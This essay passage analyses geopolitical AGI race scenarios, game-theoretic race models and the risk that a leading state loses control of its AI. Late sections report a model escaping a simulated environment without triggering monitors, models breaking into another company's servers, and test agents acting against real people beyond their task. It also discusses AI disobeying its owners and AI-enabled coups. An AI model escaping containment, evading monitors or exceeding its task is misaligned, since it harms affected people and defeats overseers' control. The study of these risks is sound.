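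Some of the same people have since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they would like to happen. It proposes a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Even at that pace, the world economy might double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

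In Plan A, both governments accept the same limits on their AI and can check each other's compliance, so neither submits to the other. This outcome depends on verification working and on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to a chance of winning. Kokotajlo presents Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction.

### Eight outcomes and a model

In July 2025, RAND published eight possible geopolitical outcomes of AGI. In one, "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI independently, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China (RAND, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, 2025). Because the scenario assumes that AGI spreads, no country is far enough ahead to demand another's surrender.

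Another outcome, "The New '90s", is named after the decade following the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. American dominance in that decade didn't make Russia or China surrender. Both countries kept their governments and their nuclear weapons, and China grew rapidly. A similar period would complete the first two links of the chain and perhaps none of the others.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens (2025), examines what superpowers would do if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement prevented dangerous development. If it proves possible to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival, they expect a race that ends in one of three ways: one superpower gains dominance that nobody can challenge, a superpower that is about to lose attacks first, or people lose control of the AI.

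In the first of these outcomes, other governments would have to submit once the winner's lead was too large to resist. The model assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between countries, so it doesn't need to explain why a particular leader gives in. It also assumes that once AI does most AI research, the frontrunner's advantage can only grow, because the best AI produces the fastest improvements.

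The second assumption is doubtful. In the earlier arithmetic, the gap stopped growing once the rival crossed the same threshold with similar computing power. Stealing a model could also close much of the gap overnight. The assumption is more reasonable if the leader has many more chips and can keep its methods secret. Even then, the leader would have to use its AI to build satellites, interceptors and drones before it could threaten a nuclear arsenal.

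If the assumption is true, both submission and a preventive attack become more likely. Which one happens depends on factors other than the size of the lead, such as whether the lagging state thinks it can survive a war.

The model is more convincing about smaller countries. A middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it might ally itself with a superpower and hope that its ally wins and then respects its independence. Even if AI progresses more slowly, foreign AI companies could end up running large parts of the middle power's economy. Its government would then have little to bargain with, and the country could lose much of its independence without ever receiving a demand.

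### Who sets the size of the lead

All these exercises have small samples. RAND's report on Two Moonshots covers six runs, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another scenario. Payne's set of 21 games is larger, but if models like his conceded in 13 per cent of games on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no concessions in 21 games (0.87 to the power of 21). Only three models played, so the games also vary less than 21 games between different leaders would.

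Human players know they are in a game. They may be more reckless than real leaders because they won't lose a real city if they refuse an ultimatum. They may also give in more easily because they won't go to prison afterwards. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, and it could vary by player. A two-hour game is also too short to reproduce the weeks of fear and exhaustion, or the arguments with generals and party rivals, that a real leader would face.

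The biggest problem with using these wargames and scenarios to judge whether a government would surrender is that their designers decide how far ahead the leading state is and what its lead can do. Payne gave one side about 5.6 times as many warheads as its opponent but no way to destroy the opponent's. *AI 2027* lets AI overthrow a government from within. Amadori and his co-authors made the lead grow. All of them decided in advance whether AI could get around a nuclear deterrent, which is one of the main things in dispute.

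A more useful game would vary these assumptions and put people on the losing side. For example, it could give several teams of former officials the same demand but tell some that 90 per cent of their missiles would probably survive an attack and others that only 5 per cent would. It could also vary the demand, from AI inspections to surrender, and offer some of the leaders a safe exit. The results would still come from a game, but they would show whether players' decisions to submit depended more on the state of their arsenal, the size of the demand or what would happen to the leaders afterwards.

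## What if the leading state cannot control its own AI?

If a government surrenders to a rival with superintelligent AI, the rival's leaders may lack the power to decide its future, even though it expects them to. Their AI could stop obeying them, as both countries' AIs do in one ending of *AI 2027*, or a small group that controls the AI could push them aside.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that anyone who holds them should expect a race to be disastrous even for the winner.

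The winner would first have to avoid a war. If an American superintelligence would neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China's leaders have a reason to attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China's leaders might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, which is plausible only if the race is close, and a close race leaves no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't.

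The winner would also have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that if the case for racing is right, it would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. The risk would be higher because the AI would have to outclass every other country's army and AI, which probably requires extremely fast improvement. Developers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still worked on the next.

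Finally, the winner's political system would have to survive. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries.

A supporter of racing could reply that a state might pull ahead gradually, without an intelligence explosion and with more time for safety. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because rivals would see a gradual lead coming and could interfere early, and because the technology would spread abroad in the meantime. The argument about spread is stronger, since Chinese companies already copy American models within months. The argument about interference assumes that China's leaders would act on an early warning, and their public statements give little reason to expect that.

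### Power inside the winning state

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence, or how courts could enforce their rulings against it. A race makes oversight harder because the project has to be fast and secret, so the public would not understand what the agency could do until it already had the power to do it.

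A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers, any of whom can refuse to take part, but AI and robots could replace them. Atomic bombs could not, because nobody can police a city with them, and the United States had the only ones for four years without a coup. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders. This would protect the constitution only if the operators couldn't secretly train a version without those principles.

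Dividing the technology among several companies would make it harder for one group to seize power, but the companies would then race each other. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) count central control over safeguards as an advantage of a single American project, but they still rate the project's risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high.

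### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race makes AI less safe. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

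Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6, and both know this. If *e* is 1, the follower has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 0.6. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to about 0.2, so it wins with an AI that has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

If *e* is lower, the follower may prefer losing to a careful leader over winning with a reckless AI, so the leader can be safer. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

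| Enmity (*e*) | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A state that expects the winner to demand unconditional surrender has an enmity close to 1. In this model, the leading state could make its own AI safer by convincing its rival that it would demand much less. A lead of 0.2 is very dangerous when enmity is highest, but carries only a 20 per cent risk when the rival could tolerate losing.

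Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Letting the United States and China monitor each other's AI could therefore increase the risk unless they had also agreed to limit it.

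People given a similar choice don't always weigh the risks so carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who played two-player races. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less safe, though this effect was not statistically significant in every analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the players had much less at stake than a government would. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger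 may do less to slow a race than evidence that the rival is slowing down.

### What a long lead buys

Aschenbrenner (2024) agrees that reliably controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and that a rapid intelligence explosion could easily go wrong. But he thinks researchers can solve the problem, and that a healthy lead over China would help. A state two years ahead can slow down to work on safety, which a state only two months ahead may not dare to do. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this view, because in it a longer lead never increases the risk, whatever the level of enmity.

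The useful measure is how long the leader could stop before the follower catches up, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following country, calls "catch-up time". In the earlier example, the leader turns a six-month lead into one worth 60 months of ordinary progress. If it then stops, a follower working at 3 times the ordinary pace needs 20 months to catch up. A follower that has just reached the same threshold and can also work at 10 times the ordinary pace needs only six months. Stolen or published research would shorten both times.

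A long lead over China also wouldn't give an American company time for safety if another American company were a month behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three are under the same limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and 75 per cent are assumptions taken from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures. If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less.

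In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies work, so each still gains as much as before from speeding up. To use its lead for safety, the US government would have to restrain its own companies as well as stay ahead of China.

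American calls for a healthy lead could also shorten that lead if they frightened Beijing into spending more on AI, leaving the United States less time for safety. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner describes.

Each part of the Manhattan Trap depends differently on the length of the lead.

| Danger | Lead of a month or two | Lead of several years |
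|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | Less likely while it still hopes to win | More likely, if it believes in superintelligence and thinks an attack would work |
| The leader loses control of its AI | More likely, because it has no time to slow down | Less likely, if it uses the time for safety |
| A small group takes power at home | The rush encourages secrecy and emergency powers | There is more time to set rules, but no strong rival abroad to restrain the group |

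The trap is therefore strongest as a choice between a close race, in which a state could lose control of its AI, and a long lead, which could provoke an attack. It is weakest if the United States has a long lead and China is deterred from attacking. That is possible, given how sceptical Rendall and his co-authors are about preventive strikes. But the United States would still have to use the time well, and the danger to its own democracy would remain.

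### Accepting a double-digit risk

A government might race even if it knew that it could lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk if the alternative was falling behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By their account, when some scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times higher. If two countries each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent.

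An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how fear of total submission could lead a calm official to this decision. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, with fatal results for everyone. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. An official who considers those two outcomes equally bad would build it, since 10 per cent is less than 20. The official would decide against building it if they thought the Chinese project would on average be less than half as bad as human extinction.

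Developers are nowhere near Compton's limit. They and outside testers already struggle to contain systems that are still far from superintelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment, or making an AI reliably do what its developers intend, "is not solved". Until it is, developers depend on monitors to catch misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's statement, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment and did so without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which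 it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in most runs, and the test used a pre-release version without safeguards and a monitor that could not read its reasoning. Failures have also happened outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task, and it paused its riskiest tests to improve security (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

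### What the lagging state should do

If the leading state might lose control of its AI, surrender offers the lagging state little protection, because a loss of control would harm everyone. But refusing an ultimatum doesn't protect the lagging state either if the leading state continues its project. If the chance of disaster is the same either way, it cancels out of the threshold formula for surrender. The danger is a reason to stop the project, whether by agreement, sabotage or war.

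A leading state's inability to control its AI could cause a war that the lagging state would otherwise avoid. In the earlier model of preventive war, the lagging state chose peace if it could count on a quarter of the stakes in future, because peace was then worth 3.25 to it and war 3. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leading state's AI destroys everything after the first year, the value of peace falls to 2.8 (1 + 0.8 × 2.25), so the lagging state fights. This assumes that winning would end the danger, which is true only if the winner does not build the same AI.

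A possible takeover inside the leading state affects surrender more directly. In the earlier example, the rival's leader would accept reliable limits on AI only if he saw at least a 30 per cent chance of attack. If he also sees a 25 per cent chance that a small group will seize the other government's AI and leave him with a payoff of 0.1, that threshold rises to 45 per cent. Even a sincere president could not reassure him, because someone else might control the AI a year later.

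Yet the same dangers could make a limited concession attractive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.8 at the highest enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. A rival that accepted this result might agree to slow its own AI if the leading state used the extra time to work on safety. Such a deal would be conditional, and the rival would need a way to check that the leading state kept its side of the bargain.

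Katzke and Futerman think both governments should prefer to stop. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, each government's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections of the rival would not have to be very reliable.

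The result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to race alone. If winning alone is worth 8 instead of 2, a government should hold back only if it is more than 33 per cent confident that its rival will too. If winning alone is worth more than 10, the government should race whatever its rival does. Officials who are confident that they can control their AI and keep their political system intact would value winning alone this highly. Evidence that they can't would help an agreement more than better inspections would, as long as both governments believed it.

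Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, before they agree on when to use it. The switch would be useful even to governments that disagree about the danger today. Verifying a halt now seems harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They expected a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, but in late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence are selling AI to the public while using it to automate their own research. Stopping the dangerous work would therefore mean inspecting some of the world's most valuable businesses.
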